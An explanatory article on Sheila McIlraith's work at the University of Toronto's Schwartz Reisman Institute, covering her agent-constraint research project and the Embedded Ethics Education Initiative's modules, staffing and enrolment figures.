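# Sheila McIlraith at the Schwartz Reisman Institute and the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative

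## McIlraith's work at the Schwartz Reisman Institute

Sheila McIlraith is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto who studies how AI systems choose sequences of actions. She is also associate director and research lead at the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (SRI), where scholars from many disciplines study how technology affects society. In 2020 she started the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative (E3I), which adds short ethics units to ordinary computer science courses, and she still co-leads it.

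Before Toronto, McIlraith spent six years as a research scientist at Stanford University and one at Xerox PARC, a corporate research laboratory in California. On her university page, she describes her subject as sequential decision making "through the lens of human-compatible AI". In sequential decision making, each action changes what the next one can achieve, as when a robot has to open a door before it can fetch something from the room behind it. By human-compatible AI, she means systems whose decisions take account of people's purposes, norms and safety. Her more than 150 publications combine machine learning with knowledge representation, which is writing facts and rules in a form that a computer can reason with. They include work on reward machines and side effects.

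### The institute and its leadership

SRI dates from 2019, when the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman made a large gift to the University of Toronto. The university's 2024 announcement, *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, gives SRI's purpose as bringing together experts from the three campuses to steer AI development towards safety and human welfare. The institute's *Who We Are* describes it more broadly as a "research and solutions hub" for understanding technologies, societies "and what it means to be human".

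Gillian Hadfield, whose research draws on economics, political science and the study of cultural evolution, was the institute's first director. She stepped down as director at the end of 2023 and finished her term as the institute's chair in mid-2024. She has since gone to Johns Hopkins University, on leave from Toronto. David Lie, a computer security researcher, began a four-year term as director on 1 July 2024. He told the university that one of his top priorities was to make SRI and Toronto the main places in Canada, and perhaps in the world, for AI safety research and discussion.

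The university appointed two AI safety researchers from McIlraith's department to Schwartz Reisman chairs at the same time. David Duvenaud works on the governance of artificial general intelligence and on tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models. Roger Grosse applies the study of deep learning to safety. Both hold their chairs until 2029, and both have worked on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, Duvenaud during a sabbatical that has since ended. Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is the institute's strategic advisor.

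The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) made McIlraith one of its first research leads in 2019. Research leads are professors who help set the institute's research direction and run projects and public events for it. For the 2025–26 academic year, the institute renewed six leads, including McIlraith, and added two, according to its article *Eight research leads drive SRI’s mission forward with new projects*. The eight come from computer science, law, English, psychology and the philosophy of science, and their projects vary widely. For example, Nisarg Shah planned open-source tools for fair decision making, and the psychologist Michael Inzlicht planned a conference on AI companions and therapists.

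While E3I was still a pilot, the Schwartz Reisman Institute described McIlraith only as a research lead. She had become an associate director by 9 October 2023, when Vollick (2023) gave her that title in *Sheila McIlraith, Vector Institute*, a profile for CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Her research projects fall under her role as research lead, and SRI lists her leadership of E3I under her role as associate director.

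### Safety measures for organisations that deploy AI agents

Her SRI research project for 2025–26 concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body, funded the project. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the government gave CIFAR $27 million to run an independent research programme under CAISI's name, and that the programme had put $2.4 million into 12 projects by the end of 2025. Ten of its awards were Catalyst Grants. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes these as worth $100,000 each for one year, with support for up to two postdoctoral researchers. McIlraith's grant is titled "Formalizing constraints for assessing and mitigating agentic risk".

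McIlraith's project focuses on deployers, the organisations that put agents to work. A deployer knows which laws apply in its setting, what the profession expects and what customers would find offensive, whereas a company that trains a general-purpose model cannot know every setting in which people will use it. The project concentrates on small and medium-sized enterprises because, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, they often lack the tools and expertise to prevent harmful behaviour by the agents they use. Unlike a large bank, which can hire a team to test an agent before customers use it, a dental practice will probably use the product as supplied.

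The project is meant to let such an organisation add two sorts of constraint to an agent. The first is requirements specific to a sector or jurisdiction, such as a province's privacy rules for health records. The second is behavioural constraints such as social norms, which people in a workplace follow although the law does not require them to. Both are added through what Brooks calls a Desired Behavior Specification, a description of how the agent should act from which human-readable rules can be derived. Brooks gives the example of a system that extracts a set of formal rules from a training manual.

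An invented case shows what that could involve. Suppose a pharmacy's manual tells staff to confirm a caller's identity before discussing a prescription. McIlraith's research page lists several formal languages in which she has written safety constraints, among them linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens in what order. In that notation the pharmacy's rule becomes

¬disclose **W** verified

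where ¬ means "not" and **W** means "until, or forever if the second thing never happens". The agent must not disclose a prescription until it has verified the caller, and if it never verifies the caller it must never disclose. The pharmacist can read the rule, with a little help, and see whether it matches what the manual meant. A program can also check it mechanically against a record of what the agent did.

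Brooks says the project combines context-specific evaluation, reward modelling and alignment. In the pharmacy, evaluation would mean running the agent through practice calls and counting how often it broke the rule. Reward modelling means building a function that scores an agent's behaviour, so that training can push the agent towards higher scores. A formal rule could supply part of the score. Alignment is the broader effort to make a system pursue what its users want. Brooks says the final aim is a "distributed governance model". Given the emphasis on deployers, this presumably means that the firms that build agents and the many organisations that use them would share responsibility for the agents' conduct.

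The approach would appeal to a firm with no machine learning staff, because checking a list of rules takes less expertise than checking a neural network. But manuals are written for people, and they leave out what any sensible employee would know. Social norms are left out most often, because hardly anyone writes them down, so a system that extracts rules from documents will find statutory requirements more easily. The system also has to decide whether a given sentence on the telephone counts as disclosing a prescription, and it can get that wrong even though the formula above is exact.

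The public record so far covers only the project's aims, so it is hard to tell how much progress it has made on these problems. Davidson, reviewing the CAISI programme's first year for CIFAR in January 2026, highlighted three other projects and reported no findings from McIlraith's. No paper describing the rule-extraction system, or tool that a small firm could use, appears to have been released. This is not strong evidence against the project, because its one-year grant was announced in June 2025 and academic papers commonly appear a year or more after funding.

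Two postdoctoral researchers worked on the project with her. Toryn Klassen's research has often combined logic, the modelling of beliefs and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, according to the Vector Institute's *Toryn Klassen*. The Vector Institute is the Toronto AI research centre where McIlraith holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Silviu Pitis has a law degree from Harvard and a doctorate in computer science, which is a useful combination for a project that tries to turn legal requirements into constraints on software. On his homepage, Pitis now writes about the fellowship in the past tense and describes himself as an incoming assistant professor at the University of Michigan.

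### Public events and outside posts

Research leads also work with the public, and McIlraith's main public project is an anthology she is developing with Karina Vold, a philosopher and fellow research lead. They have asked thinkers from different fields to reflect on how AI may shape economies, cultures and human life. The Schwartz Reisman Institute announced it as a free online volume in several languages, with a public launch event where the contributors would talk to one another.

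She also moderates some of the institute's seminars. The Schwartz Reisman Institute (2025) listed her as moderator for a talk on 5 November 2025 by Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, "Closed worlds and the constitutive outsides of artificial intelligence". She was one of four experts on a panel about AI safety, which the University of Toronto reported in *U of T experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics*. The university also noted that she and 24 co-authors published a paper on extreme AI risks in *Science* in May 2024.

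Outside Toronto, she sits on CAISI's Research Council and holds a 2025 AI2050 Senior Fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research. The fellowship funds a different approach to the question behind the CAISI project of how to get an agent to respect people its instructions do not mention. Schmidt Sciences' *Sheila McIlraith* gives the project's goal as "Purposeful Theory of Mind". Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to oneself and to others. An AI system would use that ability to consider how its actions affect other people's welfare and agency, and would have an incentive to take those effects into account when pursuing its objectives. In the CAISI project, the deployer writes down what the agent must and must not do, whereas here the agent would have to work some of it out from its understanding of the people around it. This might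 help with norms that no manual contains, but it would also be harder for an outsider to check.

Her most visible outside post is chair of the standing committee of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. The study grew out of a panel on the long-term future of AI that met in 2008 and 2009 under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Eric Horvitz thought the panel's questions were too large for a single study and proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford University accepted in 2014. According to AI100, the standing committee looks after the programme's mission, frames the questions, and every five years recruits a separate study panel of researchers to answer them.

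The division between the standing committee and the study panel matters for reading the third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, which came out in November 2026. Smith (2026) conflates the two in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, describing the international committee as the panel that answered the study's 12 standing questions. According to *AI100* (2026), a notice from Stanford HAI, which administers the study, the standing committee commissioned the report and a panel chaired by Michael Wooldridge produced it. McIlraith therefore helped choose the report's questions and the people who answered them, but the conclusions are those of Wooldridge's panel.

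### How the ethics initiative began

E3I is older than all of these projects. Soon after becoming a research lead in 2019, McIlraith argued to Hadfield that computer science at Toronto needed an embedded ethics programme. She pointed to Harvard University's existing programme, Embedded EthiCS. According to *Ethics from the bottom up*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article from the pilot phase, Hadfield saw at once how the idea fitted the institute's mission. Barbara Grosz, co-founder of the Harvard programme, and Jeff Behrends, a leader of its faculty team, supported the Toronto group as it developed its own version. McIlraith and Diane Horton, a teaching professor in computer science, led the pilot, and the team included philosophers from the start.

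Embedded ethics means teaching ethics in short units inside technical courses, where each unit addresses a question raised by that day's technical topic. For example, a student learning to store and query personal data would discuss privacy in the same course. The usual alternative is a separate course on ethics or on computing and society, often with a different instructor and no programming.

Horton told the institute that students who meet an ethical question as they learn a technique should still connect the two when they later use the technique at work. This is a plausible reason for embedding, though a separate course gives students more than an hour or two to follow an argument.

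McIlraith's reasons have more to do with the work graduates go on to do. She told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that technologists used to build systems for one purpose or one industry, such as tax returns or company inventory, but now "technology impacts the way all of us live, work, and interact with each other". She added that the leaders of new technology companies have often only just finished a computer science degree. Graduates who don't become leaders will still be "on the front lines": "They'll be the ones writing the code, developing the ..." If the person who writes the code makes the design decision, an ethics specialist who reviews the finished product arrives too late. Emma McClure, a philosopher on the first team, made the same point by contrasting ethical behaviour that comes "from the bottom" with rules that a specialist imposes from outside.

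McIlraith said the team wanted "to teach students how to think, not what to think," and denied that it was "proselytizing about 'right' or 'wrong.'" The aim was for students to learn to identify ethical questions. This only partly answers the concern that a computer science department might start telling students what is right and wrong, because somebody still chooses which questions the class considers.

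McIlraith thinks that ensuring AI benefits humanity will take more than better-trained computer scientists. When Lie became director in 2024, she told the University of Toronto that AI "is no longer the sole purview of computer scientists" and that the work would require experts from many disciplines. She also said that threats were "already upon us" and that it was time to act.

The weak point in her case for the programme is the step from noticing a problem to acting on it. A junior programmer may see that a feature will harm some users but have no authority to change it, or have good reason to keep quiet. E3I's leaders seem to have had this in mind, since Vollick describes the programme as intended to give students the "knowledge, skills, and incentives" to bring ethics into the design of technology. A few hours of teaching can plausibly supply some of the knowledge and some practice in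 the skills, but a university course has much less influence over incentives, which come mostly from employers.

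## How an ethics module is designed and taught

The E3I team writes each module, a short teaching unit, for a specific course. A course instructor and a philosopher look for a point where the technical material naturally raises an ethical question. In a database course, for example, students learn how a system deletes data, then discuss when a company should agree to a user's request to delete something. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, faculty from both disciplines design and teach each module together.

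Steven Coyne, a philosopher with a joint appointment in computer science, said in the University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics* that his colleagues tell him about ethical problems they have found in their class material, and he looks for "distinctions and ideas that illuminate those problems". Benjamin Wald, a philosopher on the first team, said in the university's *Pilot program embeds ethics into U of T undergraduate CS courses* that a student may spot an issue without knowing how other people have discussed it or how to put the concern into words.

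A module usually starts before class, with videos or a quiz on the main concepts. About two hours of class time follow, split between short lectures and exercises. Students then do a small graded task, either reflective writing or an ethical component of the course project. The task counts for little of the grade. In one first-year course, the writing task was worth 1%, according to Somerset's *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, a summary of the team's 2022 paper. Even a small mark may be useful, since Harvard's team reported in *Embedded EthiCS* (2019) that when the assignment counts and the course's own instructor attends the class, students understand that the faculty consider ethical reasoning part of the course.

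The Toronto team works from three principles: teach students how to think and not what to think, treat ethics as a design principle, and keep discussion safe and not personal. Treating ethics as a design principle means that programmers should consider it while they are making decisions such as what data a program collects. To keep discussion safe, the modules use fictional stakeholders, who are people or groups that a design decision affects. The team gives each one a name, a picture and a backstory. Students argue for the character's view, which Horton told the university lets them work through an issue "without having to say, 'This is what I think.'" McIlraith added that arguing for an opinion they may not hold encourages empathy. A possible drawback is that students who always speak for somebody else can avoid examining their own opinions.

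The University of Toronto's *Modules* also lists four teaching goals: to connect ethics strongly to the course content, to make students feel safe sharing opinions, to make the modules enjoyable, and to leave students keen to learn more about ethics in technology. These goals concern the experience of the class rather than how well students reason afterwards, although individual modules set their own learning goals.

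### The contact-tracing module

Maryam Majedi, Emma McClure and Wald wrote a module on contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, with contributions from Horton and McIlraith. The University of Toronto's *Contact Tracing* describes two one-hour classes for a first-year programming course in which students are learning about graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. In the module, each node is a person, and an edge joins two people who were close to each other at about the same time. When someone tests positive, a program can follow the edges from that person's node to find everyone who needs a warning.

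Majedi later reused the material at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and her slides show how the lesson can be taught. In Majedi (2023), *Beyond Code*, students first consider how to make the system more powerful, which takes more data. With people's ages and health profiles, it could put those most at risk first, and with their locations, it could find crowded places and infected areas. Students then get a table of where five people were and when, and guess what else it reveals. They can work out one man's home and workplace, a party he went to, who hosted it and who his partner may be.

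The table below is an invented illustration of the same exercise, with four people and three places.

| Person | Place | Arrived | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | P | Monday 19:00 | Tuesday 07:30 |
| Ben | P | Monday 18:00 | Tuesday 08:00 |
| Ben | Q | Tuesday 08:30 | Tuesday 16:30 |
| Chloe | Q | Tuesday 09:00 | Tuesday 17:00 |
| Ana | R | Tuesday 08:00 | Tuesday 12:00 |
| Dev | R | Tuesday 07:30 | Tuesday 17:30 |

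Joining everyone who was in the same place at the same time gives this graph, with the place marked on each edge:

```
Chloe ---(Q)--- Ben ---(P)--- Ana ---(R)--- Dev
```

If Dev tests positive, the program follows his one edge and warns Ana. That is all contact tracing requires, but anyone with the table can infer much more. Ana and Ben both spent the night at P, so they probably live together, and Q is probably where Ben and Chloe work. If a map shows that R is a dialysis clinic, Dev's ten hours there look like a shift and Ana's four like treatment, so someone may conclude that she has kidney disease, though nobody entered a health record. The guess could be wrong, since she may have been keeping a relative company, and she would have trouble correcting it if she didn't know about it.

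After students identify the problem, they consider who would be concerned about it. Each group in the University of Toronto's *Contact Tracing and Privacy Module 1* gets one character and answers three questions: whether the character would care more about privacy or public health, which details suggest this, and how those details explain the character's priorities. The characters have reasons to care about both. Mike, an international student, walks dogs without a work permit. He meets many people and could easily catch the virus, but he fears deportation if the app shares his data with the government. Serge hasn't told his disapproving family that he is gay. The app could out him if it revealed his visits to his boyfriend, but his boyfriend has a chronic illness and Serge is afraid of infecting him.

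For homework, students write 100 to 200 words about a new character. They can choose a care-home resident who longs to see her grandchildren but has been the target of an identity scam, or an emergency doctor who protects patients' confidentiality but fears having to ration ventilators. The marking scheme in *Contact Tracing and Privacy Module 1* runs from 0 to 2, and full marks require a proper paragraph, a clear position and details from the case that support it.

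The follow-up class begins with remedies. Removing names is the obvious one, but it fails in the illustration. If a number replaces Ana's name, the data still includes her nights at P and her Tuesday morning at the clinic. Anyone who knows that Ana and Ben live together at P and that Ben works at Q can put both names back. Limited collection, which means gathering only the data that the purpose requires, works better because a system cannot leak locations it never recorded.

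Students test this on a second design, in which each phone has an anonymous key and stores only the keys of phones it has been near, with the times. In the exercise from the University of Toronto's *Contact Tracing and Privacy Module 2*, one phone has logged four keys and another three. Students draw the graph and find the four people to warn if the first phone's owner tests positive. They then try to infer anything about the people behind the keys, or whether there was a gathering. The data no longer reveal homes, workplaces or clinic visits. But Majedi's answer, that students can extract no additional information, is slightly too strong, because someone who met only one person that week and then receives a warning knows who is ill.

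Some of the benefits are also lost, because health officials can no longer use the data to find infected areas, decide who should be vaccinated first or study how the disease spreads. Students spend the rest of the class defending a choice between privacy and these benefits. In the *Module 2* group exercise, App A tracks users by GPS, keeps their travel history permanently and may share it with the police to enforce social distancing. App B uses Bluetooth to record that two users met, collects nothing else and keeps the record for no more than two weeks. Groups have two minutes to choose one, and they flip a coin if they disagree.

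The students then spend six minutes justifying their choice to two characters. Sahar is a public health official who needs travel histories to follow new variants, but she knows that people won't install an app they distrust. Isaac works in a grocery store and hides a chronic illness from his employer because he is afraid of losing shifts. A group that chose App B has to tell Sahar why she can't have the travel histories. A group that chose App A has to tell Isaac why a server will keep a permanent record of his movements. In both cases, the students must point to something the app does for that person and explain why it doesn't do everything the person wanted.

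Assigning the app by coin toss makes sense because the exercise is practice in justification, which a group can do with either app. The homework repeats the task with two other characters, and students may switch to the app they prefer. Under the *Module 2* marking scheme, the choice of app does not affect the mark, and students get full credit for two clearly organised paragraphs that match the app's features to details about each character and acknowledge which of the characters' wishes it does not meet.

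### Vaccines, recommendations and games

A module in a third-year algorithms course pairs a technical idea, network flow, with an ethical one, distributive justice. Students learn to calculate the most that can pass through a network whose links each have a limited capacity, and they consider what makes a division of goods fair. In *Ethics of Algorithms for Resource Allocation*, Coyne, Kush and Shah cast the student as an intern who has to send vaccines from warehouses to countries. Maximising the flow delivers the most doses. The class then asks whether the constraints were appropriate and whether the result respects each country's legitimate claims.

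Polls illustrate the difficulty. In one from the University of Toronto's *Embedded EthiCS* (2023), the slides for that autumn's class, two countries each request 10 million doses. One allocation gives them 6 million and 10 million, and the other gives each 7.5 million. A maximum-flow algorithm would select the first because it delivers 16 million doses rather than 15 million. In another poll, the countries request 10 million and 5 million doses. They can receive 4 million and 2 million, in proportion to their requests, or 3 million each. Both allocations deliver 6 million doses, so maximizing the total doesn't settle the choice, and somebody has to decide what fairness requires. Coyne and colleagues conclude that the way a programmer formulates a problem matters as much ethically as the solution.

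The University of Toronto's *Embedded Ethics Module* sets out a 110-minute plan for the same class, with two 20-minute group exercises, 15 minutes of discussion after each, and 15 minutes for three polls. The module counted for 5% of the course grade, including 1% for completing surveys.

The machine learning module covers recommender systems, the programs that choose what a user sees next on services such as Netflix. Its technical topic is the objective, the quantity that a system is designed to increase. In *Recommender System Objectives*, Coyne and Grosse have students compare measures of engagement such as clicks and screen time. Students then vote on whether several invented systems trouble them because of harm to others or because of manipulation. These concepts help because a user can enjoy every video and still object to how the system kept them watching. For homework, students had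 to argue in 250 to 300 words whether one proposed remedy would help (University of Toronto, *Embedded Ethics Reflection*, 2021). They could choose measures of well-being, more control for users, or payment for better data. Kainth taught a version of the module as recently as the summer of 2026 (*Embedded Ethics*, 2026).

The class on video games includes a staged interruption, which Coyne and Engels describe in *Addiction and Computer Game Design*. The computer science instructor explains techniques for making a game compelling, then presents, more and more provocatively, psychological methods that keep people playing, such as operant conditioning, which uses rewards to shape behaviour. The philosopher, sitting unannounced among the students, asks whether this is about fun or addiction. After some argument, the instructor invites the philosopher to the front, and the class discusses how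 fun differs from addiction and what limits designers should set themselves. Steve Engels, who teaches the course, told the University of Toronto that the topic felt like a natural extension of his lecture. It also comes at a useful time, when students are trying to make their own games hard to put down.

Only three of the eight modules on the university's published list are about AI systems. They cover recommender systems, bias in image understanding and the tendency to treat language programs as if they were human. The other five are about contact tracing, games, vaccine allocation, accessible software and data visualisation. The list is incomplete, since it omits the database lesson on deletion, but it suggests that E3I covers the ethics of computing generally and is not centred on McIlraith's own research on AI safety.

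### Embedded modules or a separate course

Horton, Liu and McIlraith give three reasons for embedding ethics: students meet an ethical question as they learn the relevant material, they meet such questions several times during a degree, and the teaching doesn't depend on their choosing an ethics course. The last reason is the easiest to support. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites a review of 250 programmes, 33% of which required a separate course in computing ethics. Where no such course is required, it mostly reaches students who already care about the subject, whereas a module in a required programming course reaches everyone who takes that course.

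Harvard's team taught two electives that combined computer science with ethics, and noticed that even committed students lost sight of ethical questions once they were absorbed in a technical task. The team hoped that repeated practice would make ethical thinking a habit. This is weak evidence for embedding, because the students forgot about ethics even in courses that were partly about it. The effect of one or two hours in an algorithms course could fade at least as fast. Embedding therefore depends on repetition to work, and *Embedded EthiCS* describes the idea that repetition will form a habit as a hypothesis.

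Another argument against teaching ethics only in separate courses is that students may conclude it is somebody else's job if it never comes up in a technical class, as *Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes* (2021) warns. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) reports that a growing number of scholars share this worry. It is reasonable, though students can also infer from a module worth 1% of the grade that ethics is a low priority.

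The main objection to embedding is lack of time. Toronto's separate course, Computers and Society, runs for a full term. The University of Toronto's *CSC 300* (2024) lists 12 two-hour lectures and 11 tutorials. Students spend whole weeks on theories of ethics, surveillance, the mining of minerals for electronics, gender, and race, and written assignments make up 60% of the grade. In the vaccine class, by contrast, each poll on fairness gets about five minutes. That is enough time for a student to learn that two ideas of fairness conflict, but not how philosophers have defended either.

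*AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) makes the related complaint that modules tied to particular cases leave students without a general framework to carry from one problem to the next. E3I partly answers this by teaching stakeholder analysis, which students practise on contact tracing in first year and on vaccines in third year. This gives them a common method for finding out who is affected, but it doesn't help them decide what to do when two stakeholders both have good claims.

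Embedding also depends on instructors who are willing to give up class time. *Embedded EthiCS* describes computer scientists who felt unqualified to discuss ethics and were reluctant to try. Working with a philosopher reduces that problem, and Harvard's team estimated that supporting a module usually takes the instructor about three hours. But the team also found that modules work best when the instructor helps design them and attends the class, which a department can't easily compel. Coverage can therefore be uneven. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* found that none of Harvard's modules engaged with the standard material of a theory of computation course. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) cites earlier research that found modular teaching hard to extend to more courses and more kinds of courses.

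Other critics think students need to study justice and power at length. Moudgalya and Zeller (2024), in *The Need for More Justice-Oriented Courses in Undergraduate Computer Science Curricula*, examined 20 top-ranked American universities. Fewer than half had computer science courses explicitly about ethics or about racial, gender, accessibility or environmental justice, and at those that did, such courses made up less than 5% of the curriculum. Ferdman and Ratti (2024), in *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, object that embedded programmes leave their learning goals vague and confuse the ethics of individual conduct with ethics at the level of society. They want the teaching to include a separate political dimension.

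The contact-tracing module shows what they have in mind. Students decide which app a designer should build, which is a question about individual conduct. Whether the police should be able to see a health database at all is a question for legislatures and courts, and a programmer who chooses App B has not settled it. The module raises the issue through Mike's fear of deportation but leaves no time to pursue it, whereas Computers and Society does. Toronto teaches both, so students who meet ethics in the modules can study it in depth if they choose to take the separate course. A department that can offer only one has a harder decision. Modules seem better if most of its students would otherwise get no ethics teaching, and a required course seems better if the department can impose one.

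### Does choosing the questions take a position?

The marking is the easiest place to check the promise to teach "how, not what", and the promise holds up well there. A student can defend either app and get full credit. The Schwartz Reisman Institute says that E3I has students navigate issues independently "rather than advocating for a particular viewpoint", and the published worksheets support this on the choice between the two apps.

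The choice of questions is less neutral. The worksheets frame contact tracing as a trade-off between privacy and public health, and they offer two apps. App A combines location tracking with permanent storage and possible police access. The worksheets leave out an obvious compromise, an app that tracks location but deletes the data after two weeks and never shares it with the police. Of the seven characters in the worksheets and homework, five worry about what might happen to their own data, while the strongest advocates for public health are two professionals, the official Sahar and the emergency doctor Olufemi. If a bereaved daughter replaced Sahar, a class might lean towards public health instead.

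Some of the content also openly takes a side. In her California slides, Majedi asks whether the innocent have nothing to hide, and answers by citing people fleeing domestic abuse, the risk of discrimination and the chance that a government will misuse data later. These are good arguments, but they support one side, that privacy is valuable. E3I's second principle, that ethics should inform design, is likewise a view about what programmers ought to do.

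This isn't indoctrination. Any class has to start from some question, and few people would want one that was neutral about whether privacy matters. "How, not what" is best read as a promise about conclusions. The team doesn't appear to have answered the objection about framing directly, but the vaccine class partly addresses it. Near the end, the instructors tell students that they have concentrated on distributive justice and that ethics has many other aspects. The contact-tracing exercise leaves less room to question its framing. Groups with extra time can discuss changes to the app they picked, but a student who thinks nobody should build either app still has to choose A or B.

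## How the programme is staffed and how it grew

Designing a class like the one on contact tracing takes a computer scientist and a philosopher, and someone has to teach it each time the course runs. E3I could therefore grow only as fast as it found people to do this work and money to pay them.

### The faculty leads and the teaching team

Four faculty members lead E3I. McIlraith is the only one with a leadership post at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, where the other three are faculty affiliates. Horton leads the studies of how the modules affect students. David Liu is the computer science department's associate chair for undergraduate studies, which presumably helps the team secure two hours of class time in a required course. According to *Building an Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, the University of Toronto's notice for a 2024 webinar series, he has also helped create three data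 science courses that cross departments.

The same notice calls Coyne, the philosopher among the four, the programme's "main ethicist". He prepares the modules and delivers them with computer science instructors, and he also teaches moral, political and legal philosophy, according to the University of Toronto's *Steven Coyne*. His joint post is a contractually limited term appointment, which ends on a set date unless the university renews it. Coyne, Horton and Liu all belong to Toronto's teaching stream, for professors whose main duty is teaching, while McIlraith also runs a research programme. The university hasn't published a breakdown of the leads' hours, so it is hard to tell how much of the daily work she does.

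In the pilot, each partner supplied one member of the teaching team. Wald came from a postdoctoral fellowship at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Majedi was a postdoctoral fellow in computer science, and McClure was finishing a doctorate in philosophy. Nina Wang, a doctoral student in psychology, helped design the studies and analyse the results. All three original teachers have since left. McClure is now an assistant professor at St. Mary's University, and Majedi took the contact-tracing lesson to California.

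Graduate students have since taken over much of their role. The University of Toronto's *People* lists one for 2022–23 and four for each of the next three years, most of them doctoral students in philosophy. The 2025–26 group consisted of Joshua Brecka, Andrew Doppenberg, Renee Sirbu and Stanley Zhang. They held the SRI Embedded Ethics Graduate Teaching Fellowship, which is open to graduate students in philosophy and neighbouring fields who work as teaching assistants for E3I. It makes them members of the institute's research community and pays a stipend that rises with experience:

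| Year as a fellow | One term | Two terms |
|---|---|---|
| First | $400 | $1,000 |
| Second | $600 | $1,400 |
| Third | $800 | $1,800 |

These stipends appear to be paid on top of a teaching assistant's wages. They would total only $7,200 even if all four fellows were in their third year and worked both terms, so most of E3I's cost must be wages and salaries.

The pay scale rewards people for staying, since two terms always pay $200 more than twice the rate for one. That makes sense because a philosopher has to learn enough about graphs or network flow to teach beside a computer scientist. But none of the 13 graduate students on the university's lists appears in more than one year. The lists may name each person only once, but if they are complete, E3I trains a new team every autumn.

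### Who provides what

The Schwartz Reisman Institute helps fund the programme, runs the fellowship and hosts events where the team explains its methods to outsiders. The computer science department also contributes money, but its larger contribution is its courses, including class time, instructors and a small share of the marks. The philosophy department, which the university describes as an associate of the programme rather than a full partner, shares Coyne's post and has trained most of the graduate teachers.

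Toronto's Faculty of Arts and Science is the third main funder, according to the University of Toronto's *About Us*, and UnitE Investments supports the fellowship. The university has not published the amounts, so another department can't work out what a module costs per student.

### How many students the programme reaches

The university has published several totals, which count different things.

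| Academic year | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Computer science students in the pilot's first year | 400 |
| 2023–24 | Enrolments in computer science courses with modules | Nearly 5,000 |
| 2023–24 | Enrolments in other E3I programming in computer science | 3,200 |
| 2023–24 | Students in courses outside computer science | More than 1,500 |
| 2024–25 | Students registered in courses with E3I programming | Close to 10,000 |
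| Undated, after the 2025 award | Yearly enrolments in computer science | Roughly 9,000 |
| Undated, after the 2025 award | Yearly enrolments in other disciplines | Close to 2,000 |

An enrolment is one student in one course. Someone who takes the algorithms, machine learning and video game courses in the same year counts three times, so there are fewer students than enrolments. The university hasn't said how many fewer. The 400 in the pilot were probably nearly all different people, because few courses had modules then.

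"Programming" here means activities, not code, and it includes more than the modules. The university has not explained what the other activities are. A University of Toronto news story from spring 2024 described the figure in two ways. Its subheading put more than 8,000 students in courses featuring modules, while its text referred to courses with E3I programming. The wording in the text fits the breakdown in *About Us*, where nearly 5,000 and 3,200 add up to a little over 8,000. The figure of nearly 5,000 is therefore the closest comparison with the pilot's 400, and it represents about a twelvefold increase in three years.

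Growth since then looks much slower. Including students outside computer science, the 2023–24 total was about 9,700. Bedwell (2025), in *U of T CS ethics education initiative recognized*, gives close to 10,000 for the following year, which probably also covers every discipline. If it covered computer science alone, enrolments there would have risen by about a fifth and then fallen, because the Schwartz Reisman Institute later put computer science at roughly 9,000 a year. The institute also gave a total of nearly 11,000, which is the closest available figure for 2025–26, though the institute did not say which year it covers.

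Neither of the later totals separates modules from other programming. If the 2023–24 proportions still held, about 5,500 of the 9,000 computer science enrolments would include a module.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Get Involved* puts the programme's cumulative reach at over 10,000 students as of 2025, but the enrolments for 2023–24 and 2024–25 alone come to almost twice that. Both figures could be right if the cumulative one counts each student once and each took about two courses. Or somebody may have copied a yearly total and called it cumulative.

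The programme has grown mostly by reusing its material. According to the University of Toronto, by the end of 2023–24 the team had designed 10 modules and delivered them in 65 course offerings (an offering is one course in one term), so each module had run six or seven times on average. Reuse saves work in designing classes but less in teaching them, because a discussion exercise needs people in the room who can respond to what students say.

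### A module every year

In 2021, the team wanted every computer science student to encounter ethics modules at several points in the degree. By 2024 the target was more precise, though the university described it in two ways. *About Us* said that by 2025 a typical student would have at least one module in each of four years. The University of Toronto's *Initiative trains U of T students to integrate ethical considerations* went further, saying that by the next year each student would encounter modules in at least one or two courses annually.

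The published modules make the weaker target possible, since there is one in a first-year course, two in second-year courses, two in third-year courses and three in fourth-year courses. But the fourth-year modules are in specialised courses on video game design, natural language processing and image understanding. A student who spends that year on operating systems and compilers may get no ethics module, unless the team has added some that are not on the list.

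Total enrolments don't show whether E3I met its target, because some students may take more courses with modules than others. If a department has 3,000 students and 9,000 enrolments, every student might take three such courses, or half might take five and the other half only one. The Schwartz Reisman Institute says the modules are part of courses in every year of study, but that doesn't show how many students take those courses each year. The university could use transcripts to calculate the share of graduates who had a module every year, but it doesn't appear to have published that figure.

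According to a study by the team, summarised in the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*, a modest number of modules over a degree may be enough to sustain students' interest and confidence. Missing a year may therefore not matter much.

### Other departments and universities

McIlraith said at the start that she wanted the pilot to become "something broader". In October 2023 the four leads presented it to other Arts and Science teachers in a session called *From Pilot to Program*. That academic year, five modules reached about 1,500 students outside computer science.

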